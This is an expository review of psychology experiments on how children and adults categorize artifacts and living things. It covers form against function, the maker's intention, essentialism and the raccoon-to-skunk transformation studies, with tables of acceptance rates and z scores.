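### Familiar things with the wrong look or the wrong job

An invented tool has no established name, so people may be unusually willing to let an experimenter's story decide what to call it. In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989), Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson instead used familiar words such as "boat", "sweater" and "couch". They tested whether function is the hidden core of such concepts, the condition that decides membership when looks mislead. If it is, having a boat's function should be both necessary and sufficient for being a boat.

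Participants first described the functions of common artifacts in enough detail to distinguish them from similar ones, and other people could name the category from the description. The experimenters then gave the ordinary function to objects with odd features. One object, like a sweater, had sleeves and was worn over a shirt for warmth, but it was rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves. On a scale of category membership from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), objects with normal features averaged 6.58 and those with odd features 4.35. Five of the 12 odd objects fell below the midpoint, so having the right function was not sufficient for membership.

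In a second experiment the objects kept their normal appearance but had different functions. One had a wedge shape, a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but its purpose was to hold dangerous criminals offshore. Another looked the same but collected samples of sea life under sterile conditions, and no one was ever allowed aboard. Ratings fell as the function moved away from the normal one, but even descriptions that explicitly denied the normal function averaged 4.14, and seven of the 12 stayed above the midpoint, so the normal function was not necessary either.

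Malt and Johnson argue that a wider definition of the functions would include too much. If a boat is whatever holds things above water, rafts and life preservers are boats too. This answers the possible objection that their definitions are too narrow, and that the unmanned vessel does a boat's job because it carries something over water.

In the better-known 1992 version of this work, people accepted objects with a normal appearance and an unusual function 58% of the time, but objects with an unusual appearance and a normal function only 25% of the time. Hampton and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that participants gave more weight to appearance than to function. The 1989 ratings suggest a more even weighting, since the rating of 4.35 for the wrong appearance lies between the averages for the two most distant kinds of wrong function. Both sets of results support the conclusion that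 neither property alone determines whether people accept an object.

The mop scenarios of Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman, published in 2004, gave almost the opposite ranking. In one story, a woman attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a long stick so that she can wipe up spilled water, and a man later uses the object to wipe up a spill. Other versions changed one element at a time. The woman might assemble the object by accident, the bundle might consist of plastic bags, or the man might use the object the wrong way up. People then rated how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. Changing the material or the action lowered the ratings more than removing the maker's purpose did. Hampton and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that current function consistently affected naming more than intended function did.

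Chaigneau and colleagues explained this by causal distance. The object's physical structure and the user's action directly cause it to soak up water, and the maker's plan matters mainly because it makes a suitable structure likely. Once people know that the object works, they learn little more from the plan. Setting form against function can also be misleading, because the plastic bags change how the object looks and prevent it from doing its job. Form may therefore count towards the name partly because it shows what a thing can do.

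### Three features at once

In their second experiment, Hampton and colleagues varied an object's look, intended function and current function independently. The participants, 320 students at the Catholic University of Leuven, read about objects that anthropologists had supposedly found in a secluded community in Eastern Europe. The objects were based on pairs of neighbouring categories, such as church and art gallery, tie and scarf, or taxi and ambulance. Each of the three features could come from either category in a pair, which gives eight combinations. For example, a building might look just like a church, although its builders had meant it for exhibitions and people now used it only for showing paintings. Students said whether each object belonged to a category.

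| Current function | Intended function | Accepted when the look was right | Accepted when the look was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 95% | 84% |
| right | wrong | 79% | 59% |
| wrong | right | 41% | 30% |
| wrong | wrong | 11% | 7% |

To compare the features, the researchers converted the percentages into z scores. The z score for a percentage is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve's area below it. An acceptance rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 95% gives about 1.65. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where percentages have little room to change. On average, the right current function raised an object's score by 1.89, the right intended function by 0.91, and the right look by 0.45.

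Current function outweighed the other two factors combined. Acceptance was 59% for objects with only their current function right, and 41% for objects with everything right except their current function. Appearance still mattered, since a wrong appearance alone lowered acceptance from 95% to 84%. It lowered acceptance for 22 of the 31 categories analyzed.

The effects were also nearly additive. The right intended function added between about 0.7 and 1.1 whatever the other two features were. A prototype model that treats function as one heavily weighted feature among several predicts roughly this pattern, and a strict rule about function does not. But group percentages can't exclude the possibility that each student followed a strict rule, with most going by current use and a minority by the maker's intention or by looks.

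### Why the answers differ

The ranking of the features in this experiment depends partly on its wording. In an earlier study with similar materials, current function dominated so strongly that appearance had no statistically significant effect. Hampton and colleagues needed each feature to have some effect so that they could study how the features combine. They therefore weakened current function by saying that people now used the objects only rarely, and strengthened intended function by adding that the object had actually served its purpose in the past. The gap between 1.89 and 0.91 would probably have been wider without these changes. However, participants also read in the cover story that the community was good at adapting things to new uses, which may have drawn attention to current use.

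The changes in appearance were also less drastic than Malt and Johnson's. The church with the look of an art gallery was "a large gothic building" with paintings on white interior walls, which some real churches resemble, whereas few real sweaters are made of rubber and have built-in gloves. Changes in appearance and changes in function have no common unit, so an experimenter who makes one more drastic than the other will find that it matters more. The same holds for the experiments with children, in which the more distinctive property tended to have more influence. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether form or function matters more to naming in general.

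The studies also use "function" in different senses. Malt and Johnson describe a sweater by its current function (it "is used to" provide warmth) but a boat by its intended function (it "is made to" carry people). Chaigneau and Hampton, with their colleagues, separated the two and found that current use has the larger effect, at least in stories where people know how the object now performs.

After these corrections, only an age difference remains. Adults give function great weight when they know it. Young children do so less reliably, and mainly when they can see or work out how the object's structure serves its purpose.

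### Names and categories

Malt and Sloman object to the assumption behind most of this research that the experiments all measure a single thing called categorization. In nearly all of them, participants are asked about names, such as whether a thing is a boat or which object is also a dax. But speakers inherit names from the history of their language, and they choose among them according to what a listener will understand. A person may therefore give two things different names while keeping them in the same cupboard, using them the same way and expecting the same of them.

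Their main evidence is a study they published with colleagues in 1999. Speakers of American English, Argentinean Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named photographs of 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and also sorted them by similarity. The English speakers' preferred names divided the containers into seven groups, the Spanish speakers' into 15 and the Chinese speakers' into five. The most common Chinese name covered 40 of the 60 containers, while the most common English one, "jar", covered 19. But the three groups of speakers agreed much more closely when sorting the containers by similarity than when naming them. Argentineans and Americans probably don't have different beliefs about what containers are for, so such beliefs are unlikely to explain why they name them differently.

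Hampton and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident when they had to drop "theatre" from their analysis. Flemish speakers also use the word for cinemas, and 70% of participants accepted a building with every feature of a cinema as a theatre. Their other results fit the objection too. Different students judged each object against each of the two categories in a pair. For objects such as a building that began as a church but looked like a gallery and served as one, the acceptance rates for the two names were 79% and 30%. These add up to 109%, so some objects must have qualified for both names. An object can have two names, but a system that sorts things into separate kinds would have to choose one.

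The naming experiments are still useful despite this objection, because they explain part of what makes English speakers call something a church. Function also seems to matter outside naming. Lin and Murphy found that the story people heard about the tool affected how well they detected its parts in a drawing, a task in which the tool's name plays no role. The container study itself suggests that people share a way of grouping artifacts that does not depend on their language, and function was one of the respects in which participants judged similarity.

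Kemler Nelson and colleagues' third experiment with four-year-olds confirms that asking for a name and asking about similarity are different tasks, as Malt and Sloman argue. But the children relied more on function when extending names than when judging similarity, which suggests that they took a name to identify a kind of object with a purpose, not merely a set of things that look alike. With younger children, the researchers found no difference between a naming task and one without names.

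Malt and Sloman's point applies especially to image classifiers, because their training labels are names in some language. A classifier trained on the Spanish speakers' labels from the container study would learn to call 28 of the 60 containers *frasco*, while English labels would divide those 28 among several names.

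## What an artifact was made for

In Hampton and colleagues' experiment with churches and galleries, an object's current use counted about twice as much as the use its maker intended. Several psychologists nevertheless hold that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an artifact is, and that its appearance and current use are only evidence of that intention.

Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, illustrate the maker's role with a coffee mug that holds pencils. Its intended function is to hold hot drinks, which explains why it has a closed bottom and an open top. Its current function is to hold pencils. The mug also has affordances, the actions it makes possible for a particular person whether or not anyone has thought of them, such as trapping a spider under it. The maker's intended category, the kind of thing the maker set out to produce, is distinct from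 all three. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out that someone could make a chair for a museum display without intending anyone to sit on it. A chair and a stool can also have the same intended function, seating one person, and still belong to different categories.

### The maker's intention as an essence

In 1996 Bloom proposed that an artifact category consists of the things "successfully created with the intention that they belong to the same kind" as its earlier members (quoted in Decock, 2009, *Artefacts and Categories*). By this definition, a thing is a chair if somebody tried to make a chair and succeeded. *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) sets out Bloom's argument that neither appearance nor performance can define an artifact category. Some clocks have digits, some are shaped like footballs, and clocks for blind people need no visible face. A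 broken clock is still a clock, and a tree's shadow isn't one even though people can use it to tell the time.

The "design stance" refers to a family of similar views. In Kelemen and Carey's version, the function its maker intended is an artifact's essence, the deeper cause that explains its features and fixes its kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the phrase but rejected this use of it. He wrote in 1990 that "the inventor is just another user" and that users decide what an artifact is.

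The table shows how these ideas apply to four cases. The accidental seat is a lump of spilled concrete that set at a convenient height for sitting.

| Object | Judged by intended category (Bloom) | Judged by intended function (Kelemen and Carey) | Judged by current function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair with a broken leg | chair | chair | not a chair |
| Sound chair that holds a lamp and books | chair | chair | table |
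| Accidental seat that people sit on | not a chair | not a chair | chair |
| Chair made only for display | chair | not a chair | not a chair |

The second row is open to question, because Bloom later accepted that a house can become a church or a shop, and stop being a house, because its users intend it to. If a later owner's intention can change what an object is, the owner of the chair may have turned it into a table, and the theory needs to specify when a new intention counts. Barrett and colleagues note that this reading predicts the opposite of what most experimenters took the design stance to predict. They follow those experimenters in assuming that the first maker's intention is what matters, and the studies below make the same assumption.

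Susan Gelman and Bloom told children about a newspaper that ended up in the shape of a hat. Even three-year-olds were more likely to call it a "hat" if someone had folded it that way on purpose, and "paper" if it had happened by chance.

### Lampshades and teapots

In one of Rips's stories, an object had all the features of an umbrella, but its creator had intended it as a lampshade. Adults judged it to be a lampshade. In another study from 1989, adults said an object shaped like a shower cap was not a shower cap if it was made of paper, presumably because nobody would choose paper for that purpose. But when Hampton set artifacts' intended functions against their appearance, appearance still influenced people's answers.

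*Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts* (Matan and Carey, 2001) tested whether people categorize an object by the purpose it was made for or by a later use. In one story, a woman makes an object for watering flowers, and another woman uses it to make tea. Participants said whether it was a watering can or a teapot. Other stories reversed the two purposes. Adults chose the category that matched the maker's purpose about 80% of the time, but there were only 16 of them, and three chose it in half the stories or fewer.

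Six-year-olds answered much as adults did and gave the maker's purpose as their reason. Four-year-olds were at chance in one experiment and barely above it in another. Many also had trouble remembering who had made the object and why, as if they didn't see how this mattered to the question.

Kelemen had found a preference for designed function at an earlier age. In her 1999 study, adults and four- and five-year-olds heard about invented objects, such as one that somebody designed to squeeze lemons and somebody else used to pick up snails. Both groups tended to say that the object was for its designed purpose, whether the second use was accidental or deliberate and whether it happened once or many times. In a follow-up, three-year-olds were at chance. Tamsin German and Susan Johnson, using a similar question, found no such preference among five-year-olds, but in their first test more than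 half of the adults also chose the designed purpose on half the trials or fewer, so the choice of objects may explain the result. Defeyter, Avons and German (2007) describe researchers as divided over whether design begins to matter to children at about four or about six.

### Two questions that children answer differently

Part of the disagreement arises because some experimenters asked what an object was for and others asked what it was. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, asked separate groups these two questions about the same four objects. Each object was a line drawing with two functions that adults had found about equally plausible. A participant might hear that Jack made the object for catching goldfish, that Sally used it for carrying bottles, and that it was good for both. In another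 version everyone used it for carrying bottles. One group was asked "Is it for carrying bottles or catching fish?" and the other was asked "Is it a bottle carrier or a fish catcher?"

Each participant judged four objects, so someone who guessed would average two answers that matched the design. Each figure in the table is the average number of such answers across 20 people.

| Age group | What is it for? (one person uses it differently) | What is it for? (everyone uses it differently) | What is it? (one person uses it differently) | What is it? (everyone uses it differently) |
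|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Adults went by the original design both when deciding what the object was for and when deciding what it was. Children had no preference about what it was for, but they went by the maker's intention when deciding what it was, unless everyone now used it for something else. The names contained the functions, so a child who called the object a fish catcher but was undecided about whether it was for catching fish was treating the two questions as separate. Defeyter and colleagues suggest that names depend more on convention than functions do, since nothing about a chair's structure requires the word "chair", whereas an object's structure limits what it can be for. Children may therefore let the maker name an object without thinking the maker's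 purpose has special authority, and stop using the maker's name for it when the whole community disagrees.

Some of the four-year-olds in Matan and Carey's study who chose the original category may also have done so only because they thought that makers can name what they make. The two studies still conflict on whether age matters, since Defeyter and colleagues found no difference between four- and six-year-olds on either question.

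### Broken objects

Damage makes an artifact's current function differ from its intended one, even without a story about a second owner. A cup with a hole knocked in it no longer holds water, but its maker meant it to. An object with a neat, evidently deliberate hole has never held water and was not meant to.

*How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris, 2002) reports four studies comparing broken objects with objects that seemed useless by design. After learning the name of an unfamiliar kind of object, ten-year-olds and adults extended it more readily to the broken examples, without prompting. Younger children did not, although six-year-olds often worked out the designer's intention when the experimenters asked about it, and then used it in naming. With familiar categories, four-year-olds made the distinction unprompted. *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer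 And Reason About Design Intentions* (Kemler Nelson, Holt and Egan, 2004) reports that two- and three-year-olds showed the same preference for broken examples of familiar things, even though nobody told them how the damage had happened.

Defeyter and colleagues reply that small children may have seen familiar things break and heard people go on using the same names, which would explain why children succeed with unfamiliar objects only later. They make a similar point about *Was It Designed To Do That?* (Asher and Kemler Nelson, 2008), in which preschool children could ask about unfamiliar artifacts. Children who were told a possible but implausible function asked more follow-up questions than children who were told a plausible one. The children evidently expected an object's structure to fit its purpose, but a child can expect that without thinking about a designer.

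Saying that an object is "made for" a task can still have a strong effect. Cara DiYanni and Kelemen found that an adult could persuade three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, to pick a fluffy object over a pestle for crushing cookies by misleadingly saying that the fluffy one was made for it.

### The Shuar and the Sheffield students

Nearly all these participants lived in societies full of factory-made goods, where most objects already have an intended purpose when people get them. People who have few tools and make many of them by hand might have more reason to ignore what an object was made for and use it however they can. Barrett and colleagues tested this with 24 adults from three villages of the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and 108 students at the University of Sheffield.

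Each participant heard four stories about objects that the Shuar could make. In one, a man weaves an object from string to catch fish, but the river carries it off. Another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and rests in it from then on. Participants then said whether, if they had to choose, they would call it a fishing net or a hammock. In half the stories, the finder's whole community also used such objects in the new way.

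The Shuar chose the original category 73.6% of the time and the students 62.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the community's custom lowered the figures slightly, from 75.0% to 70.8% for the Shuar and from 64.4% to 59.7% for the students, and neither drop was significant.

These results are evidence against the idea that mass production teaches people to defer to makers, but they are weaker evidence that everybody defers. About 47% of the students and 29% of the Shuar chose the original category in half their stories or fewer. The students chose it 69.3% of the time when it came first in the question and 51.0% when it came second, so they had almost no preference for it when the wording did not favour it. Barrett and colleagues suspect that some people follow the maker and others the community, and that having to choose between two names may exaggerate a slight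 preference.

### When the purpose hides other uses

Knowing what an object is for can make it harder to see what else it could do. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. In a standard kind of test, a person has to reach a high shelf and can do so by standing on a box, but somebody who thinks of the box as a container may take a long time to notice this.

German and Margaret Defeyter found in 2000 that children of six and seven showed functional fixedness and that five-year-olds showed much less of it. They suggested that younger children think an object is for whatever someone wants to do with it, so to them a box is as much a step as a container. This fits Matan and Carey's finding that design becomes important by about six. German and Barrett later found functional fixedness among the Shuar as well, which suggests that a person can acquire it without growing up among specialized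 manufactured tools.

Kelemen and Carey doubt this explanation. If attention to design causes fixedness, the children who go by design most consistently should be the most fixated, but Kelemen's studies of three- to five-year-olds found no such relation. Defeyter also asked children to think of uses for familiar things such as bricks. Seven-year-olds kept closer to the ordinary uses than five-year-olds did, but the difference disappeared when the instructions made clear that entirely new uses were acceptable. Older children may simply have learned to give the answers adults usually want.

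After seeing an adult use an unfamiliar tool once, two-year-olds went back to that tool for the same task and avoided using it for others. Casler and Kelemen (2005) consider the possibility that these children see the use as a lasting property of the tool without understanding that someone designed it for a purpose. If so, children have a fixed idea of a tool's function several years before they give weight to its design.

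### Does the intention itself count?

Malt and Johnson described a vessel made and sold to carry people over water. It was a rubber sphere pulled by a team of dolphins, with a large suction cup to keep it in place. Participants said it wasn't a boat, despite its stated purpose. Kelemen and Carey reply that the participants probably didn't believe anyone would design a boat like that. In their view, people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object, and a stated intention that doesn't account for its form is a poor explanation. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can attribute any effect of appearance to disbelief in the story.

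Bloom's definition also has trouble with the first artifact of any kind. The first person to make a chair could not have intended it to belong with earlier chairs, because there were none. Decock reports that the philosopher Amie Thomasson proposes to fix this by requiring the maker to have a substantive idea of what chairs are like and to succeed in making something that fits it.

Another objection is that the maker's intention may matter only because of what it causes, as the mop stories suggested. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011), in *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, tested this idea with invented artifacts, including a net of plant fibres that could catch fish or carry stones.

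In the first experiment, 24 Chilean students rated how far such an object was a fish-catcher in 16 versions of a story. The versions varied the maker's purpose, the net's physical state, the user's goal and how the user handled the net, but didn't mention whether it caught any fish. The net's physical state affected ratings most and the maker's purpose less, as the objection predicts. In the second experiment, 30 students rated 32 versions that also gave the outcome. The maker's purpose and the outcome had statistically indistinguishable effects on the ratings. If the purpose mattered only as a clue to whether the net works, it should have had almost no effect once students knew the outcome.

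The outcome had the largest average weight and the structure the smallest of the three. This also does not fit the idea that people value the maker's purpose as the root cause of everything else, which predicts that purpose should outweigh structure and structure should outweigh outcome. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau conclude that the maker's purpose contributes to categorization independently of any reasoning about causes. Most of the students combined purpose and outcome, and only about three seemed to rely on one alone, so in this experiment the averages did not hide two groups with opposite rules. However, the students judged the same object 32 times, which may have encouraged them to consider whatever had changed since the last version.

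The wording of the question matters for adults too. In experiments Malt and Sloman published in 2007, participants read about an object that one person made as a tea kettle and another adopted as a watering can. When a character in the story had to mention the object to someone else, participants accepted both names. Their preference depended on how long the second use had lasted, which use the listener knew about and what the object looked like. Other participants, asked what the object really was, leaned more towards the maker's name, but the same circumstances still affected their answers. This helps to explain why the maker's intention strongly influences answers in studies that ask people to choose between "teapot" and "watering can", but has less influence relative to current use in the Leuven experiment, where students judged one category at a time.

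If the maker's intention counts even in part, people need information about an object's past to categorize it. Defeyter and colleagues showed the same drawing whether Jack had made the object for fish or for bottles, so nobody could have worked out his purpose from the drawing. In the broken-object studies, the form of the damage did suggest whether somebody had intended it. But one weaver can make a string net to catch fish and another can make an identical one as a hammock.

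## Biological kinds and the theories behind them

People tend to be surer of the categories of animals and plants than of those of artifacts, even though animals and plants have no maker whose intention could decide what they are. Work by Kalish and by Estes, which Hampton and colleagues summarize, suggests that many people treat whether something belongs to a biological category as a fact that an expert could settle, but see membership in an artifact category as closer to a matter of opinion. A common explanation is that people have a theory about what makes an animal the kind of animal it is.

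In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin proposed that a category holds together because people have a theory that links its members' features. Psychologists call such categories theory-based. Murphy and Medin used "theory" loosely, for a set of mental explanations, usually causal, that a person may be unable to put into words. Someone who thinks birds have wings in order to fly, and that heavy bones would keep them on the ground, has a reason to expect wings and light bones together. Nobody has a comparable explanation for a category of peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr. The proposal also offers a reply to Goodman's objection that any two things are alike in countless ways, because a person's theory picks out the ways that matter.

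Medin and Shoben found in 1988 that people thought a straightened banana was still a banana, but a straightened boomerang was a stick. The change in shape is the same in both cases, but people presumably think that a boomerang needs its curve to work, while nothing important about a banana depends on being bent.

The theory view adds to prototype models rather than replacing them. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) describes it as a second level of explanation above the features. People still recognize a bird by its wings and beak, but their theory affects how much each feature counts. Theories can also change with age. Carey (1985) taught children that people have a spleen, and adults that people have an omentum, a membrane in the abdomen, then asked both groups which other things had one. Children said yes more readily the more an animal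 resembled a person, while adults' answers depended heavily on whether the animal had a backbone.

### Belief in a hidden nature

Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a kind share a hidden nature, or essence, that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. Medin and Andrew Ortony introduced the idea to psychology in 1989. It concerns what people believe, so it can be true of most people even if tigers have no essence. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls essentialism a cognitive bias and points out that it misleads people about species. No inherent property has to be identical in every tiger, and biologists distinguish species by looking at interbreeding populations.

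People can also be sure that something inside tigers makes them tigers without knowing what it is, which is why Gelman calls the essence a placeholder. Some people later decide that it is blood or DNA. Since people often cannot name the essence, experimenters have to infer the belief in it from what people expect of a kind.

By the age of four or five, children who hear that a newborn rabbit grew up among monkeys and never saw another rabbit tend to say that it would rather eat carrots than a banana. In another task, children learn one fact about a flamingo, which the experimenter calls a bird, and a different fact about a bat. By the same age, they tend to say that the flamingo's fact is true of a blackbird that looks like the bat. They also tend to say that a dog without its insides would not be a dog and could not bark.

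In most of these tasks an adult tells the child the animal's kind. Gelman notes that children who have to categorize an ambiguous thing on their own usually go by superficial cues such as shape, as most of the youngest children did with the jiggy. The tasks therefore measure what children expect of an animal once they know its kind, and children may form these expectations well before they can work out the kind themselves.

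### The raccoon and the coffeepot

In experiments published in 1989, Frank Keil tested whether children think that changing how a thing looks changes what kind of thing it is. He told them stories in which doctors altered one thing until it resembled another, and asked what it was afterwards. In the best-known story, doctors shave a raccoon's fur and dye it black with a white stripe, make its tail puffy and give it a supply of foul-smelling liquid. The child sees a picture of a raccoon from before the operation and a picture of a skunk from after it, so nothing in the second picture favours the answer "raccoon".

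Other stories concerned artifacts. In one, the doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle, spout and base, seal the top, cut a window in the side, attach a little stick and fill the pot with bird food. The child then says whether it is a coffeepot or a bird feeder. According to a demonstration of the method by JoVE, which publishes videos of experiments, a child who said the thing had changed kind got 1, an undecided child 2, and a child who said it was still the original kind 3. Asplin estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs.

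| School grade | Average age | Biological kinds | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Children of all three ages mostly accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. Kindergarten children tended to say, with some hesitation, that the raccoon had become a skunk, while fourth-graders nearly always said it was still a raccoon. Keil concluded that children come to rely less on characteristic features and more on an understanding of biology.

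In the artifact stories, the doctors changed both the object's looks and its use, so the results cannot show which of the two decided the answer. The doctors also evidently meant to make a bird feeder. Hampton and colleagues suggest that an artifact's kind may depend on its most recent designer. If so, Keil's result is compatible with the view that the maker's intention determines what an artifact is.

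Later writers give different ages for when children start to look past appearances. According to *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), children put more weight on internal properties by the age of four. Gelman says that children of four or five think a thing stays the same kind through a transformation, but that they don't reject the change from raccoon to skunk until seven or eight. The ages differ partly because children were told different stories. In a simpler version of Keil's task, an animal merely wore a costume, and three-year-olds understood that it was the same animal underneath, although two-year-olds did not. Young children also deny that a porcupine can turn into a cactus, but turning an animal into a plant is much less plausible than turning a raccoon into a skunk. Keil's scores suggest that by about seven and a half, most children deny that surgery can turn one mammal into another by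 changing how it looks.

The scores also depend on the interview. Asplin repeated the study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, using a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know what she expected to find. Her seven-year-olds scored 1.0 for familiar animals and plants, meaning they all went by the new appearance every time. Her ten-year-olds averaged 1.35 and her adults 1.6, far below the 2.8 of Keil's fourth-graders. Artifacts stayed at about 1.0 at every age. The gap between living things and artifacts still appeared and grew with age, but it was much smaller than in Keil's study.

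Asplin suspects that Keil's interview style influenced the children's answers. His interviewers knew the hypothesis, challenged children's first answers, and often told them what kind of parents and babies the animal had. A child who is told that the striped animal has raccoon babies has evidence about its kind, so part of the resistance that Keil recorded probably came from the interview. Asplin also removed any mention of changed behaviour from the stories she borrowed, but this can't explain her lower scores, because it should have made it easier for children to say that the animal was the same.

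She asked participants what kind of babies the animal would have instead of telling them. On the same scale, adults averaged 2.27 for the babies, compared with 1.6 for the animal itself. Eight participants, including four adults, consistently said that the animal had changed kind but that its babies would belong to the old kind. Keil had noticed something similar in several kindergarten children, who decided that the raccoon was now a skunk but were troubled that it had raccoon babies.

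Asplin's stories included species that participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a rainforest bird that the doctors made to look like a goose. People answered much as they did for raccoons and horses. Those who said the bird's chicks would be hoatzins can't have remembered this as a fact about hoatzins, so they must have applied the general principle that young belong to their parents' kind. That principle works like a rule, since it applies as easily to unfamiliar species as to familiar ones.

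### Animals that change from the inside

Keil's doctors changed the outside of the animal, but in the stories that Rips published in the same year as his pizza experiment, the change came from within. Accidental exposure to toxic waste made a birdlike creature look and behave like an insect, but it mated with one of its original kind and had birdlike young. Participants rated how similar the creature was to birds and to insects, how typical it was of each, and which of the two it probably was. On average, they rated it as more similar to and more typical of an insect, but more likely to be a bird.

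Rips also described creatures that changed naturally as they grew up. Young "sorps" looked like birds and matured into insect-like "doons", whose offspring were sorps. People rated the sorp more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect, as if it were an immature insect. Rips concluded that appearance determines typicality but not category membership, which depends on something deeper.

Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, noticed that Rips's average category ratings were close to the middle of the scale. An average near the middle can come from people who are all unsure, or from two groups who are sure of opposite answers. The researchers gave 32 Princeton students 16 similar stories and a rating scale from 1 (the original category) to 10 (the new one). After an accidental mutation, the animals averaged 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for category membership, much as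 Rips had found.

The 4.8 combined two opposing patterns of response. Twenty students consistently kept the mutated animals in their original category, and 12 consistently moved them to the new one. The 20 disagreed about animals that changed as they matured. Nine put both the young and the adult form in the category of the young, five put both in the category of the adult, as Rips's account requires, and three thought the animal changed category as it grew up. The other three were inconsistent.

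The students in this experiment had rated each animal's typicality and membership side by side, so they may have assumed that the two questions called for different answers. Hampton and colleagues therefore asked 48 other students only one kind of question each, and the difference between typicality and membership disappeared. Of the 32 students who judged membership, only eight kept the animal in its original category in any of the essentialist ways.

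In a third experiment, students at the University of Georgia chose a category for each animal both before and after it changed. The researchers expected this to bring out essentialist answers, because participants would have to say outright that an animal had switched kinds. But after the change, participants chose the new category 84% of the time when the story mentioned young of the original kind, and 95% of the time when it did not. Across the three experiments, only seven of the 110 people who judged stories with such young answered in the pattern that Rips had described.

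The majority's view is less clear. Hampton and colleagues think that many of them believed in causal homeostasis, the view that an animal's kind depends on a system of inner processes that maintain its looks and behaviour. On this view, toxic waste that rebuilds those processes can change the animal's kind, even if its young are unaffected. One student, for example, thought that the ability to make a web is the key to being a spider. Of the 12 students who moved the mutated animals to a new kind in the first experiment, ten at least sometimes mentioned something deeper than looks and behaviour.

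Alternatively, people may simply have given each animal the most convenient name, as Malt and Sloman's account of artifact names would suggest. Hampton and colleagues doubt this but do not rule it out, and in the second experiment about half of the participants who judged by appearance mentioned nothing else. Every story also stated that the animal "looked and acted just like" a member of the new category, so participants who believed that a hidden nature determines an animal's kind had little evidence to go on except its young.

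These results are compatible with Keil's. A person can think that dye and surgery do not change a raccoon's insides but that poison does. People give more essentialist answers when a story describes the animal's insides directly. Barton and Komatsu reported in 1989 that people no longer counted a horse as a horse once its chromosomes had changed, even if it looked the same, and accepted any animal with horse chromosomes as a horse.

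### How causes weigh features

If people reason about causes when they categorize, some features should count for more than others. Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues proposed that people give more weight to a feature that causes other features than to one that is only an effect. Someone who thinks that a bird's genes give it wings, and that wings let it fly, should be less willing to call a creature a bird if it lacks the genes than if it cannot fly.

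Bob Rehder treats categorization as reasoning from effects to a cause. A creature's weight, its singing and its diet of seeds are all evidence that it has bird DNA, just as a cough and a fever are evidence of an infection. Psychologists call this a common-cause model, because one hidden cause produces all the visible features. The model explains why people ordinarily judge by looks, which are usually good evidence, and why they disregard looks after an operation, when they know that the stripe came from dye.

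A common cause should also affect how features combine. Suppose a creature with three crab-like features scores 1 for resemblance to a crab. If the features add up, replacing any one of them with a lobster-like feature lowers the score by 1/3, whatever the other two are. If they multiply, and each replacement halves the score, it falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.125, so the first replacement lowers the score four times as much as the last. Hampton and colleagues expected something like this for animals, because the first mismatched feature would make people doubt that the hidden cause is present, and further mismatches would then reduce their confidence by less.

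They tested the prediction in 2009, in the companion to their experiment with churches and galleries. In the study, 375 students in Leuven read that scientists had examined what lived on a remote island long after a nuclear accident. The researchers built the creatures and plants from pairs of neighbouring categories, such as crab and lobster or grape and cherry, and used 15 pairs in the analysis. Appearance included behaviour, or taste and smell. "Innards" meant one biological detail typical of only one of the two species, such as the structure of the eyes. Offspring meant young that looked and acted like one species or the other. Students said whether each item belonged to a given category.

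| Offspring | Innards | Accepted when the look was right | Accepted when the look was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 96% | 63% |
| right | wrong | 84% | 30% |
| wrong | right | 51% | 16% |
| wrong | wrong | 22% | 12% |

The right offspring raised acceptance by 1.42 in z scores, the right appearance by 1.13 and the right innards by 0.67. A creature with a crab's eyes and a crab's young was accepted as a crab 33 percentage points less often if it looked like a lobster, though a strict essentialist should ignore appearance once there is better evidence.

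The results only partly support Ahn's proposal. A creature's offspring do not cause its looks, so their large effect can't come from their place in a chain of causes. The effect makes sense if students took the offspring as evidence of something in the parent that shaped both generations, as in Rehder's model. Innards sound closest to a cause but had the smallest effect. However, the stories gave only one detail about the innards and a whole set of looks and behaviours under appearance, so the comparison is unfair.

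The results gave better support to the prediction about combining features. For living things, replacing one feature lowered the average z score for acceptance by 1.29 when both of the other features fitted the category, by 1.29 when one did, and by only 0.43 when neither did. For artifacts, the drops were 1.04, 1.15 and 0.92, much closer to what simple addition would produce. The smaller drop for living things could have been an artefact of the 12% of answers that accepted a creature with none of the right features, since acceptance had little further to fall. However, the researchers found the same pattern in ten categories where such answers were rare.

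Simple multiplication does not fit perfectly either, because it implies that the second replacement should have a smaller effect than the first. Hampton and colleagues suggest that a feature keeps a large effect when the other two disagree, because it then decides the category.

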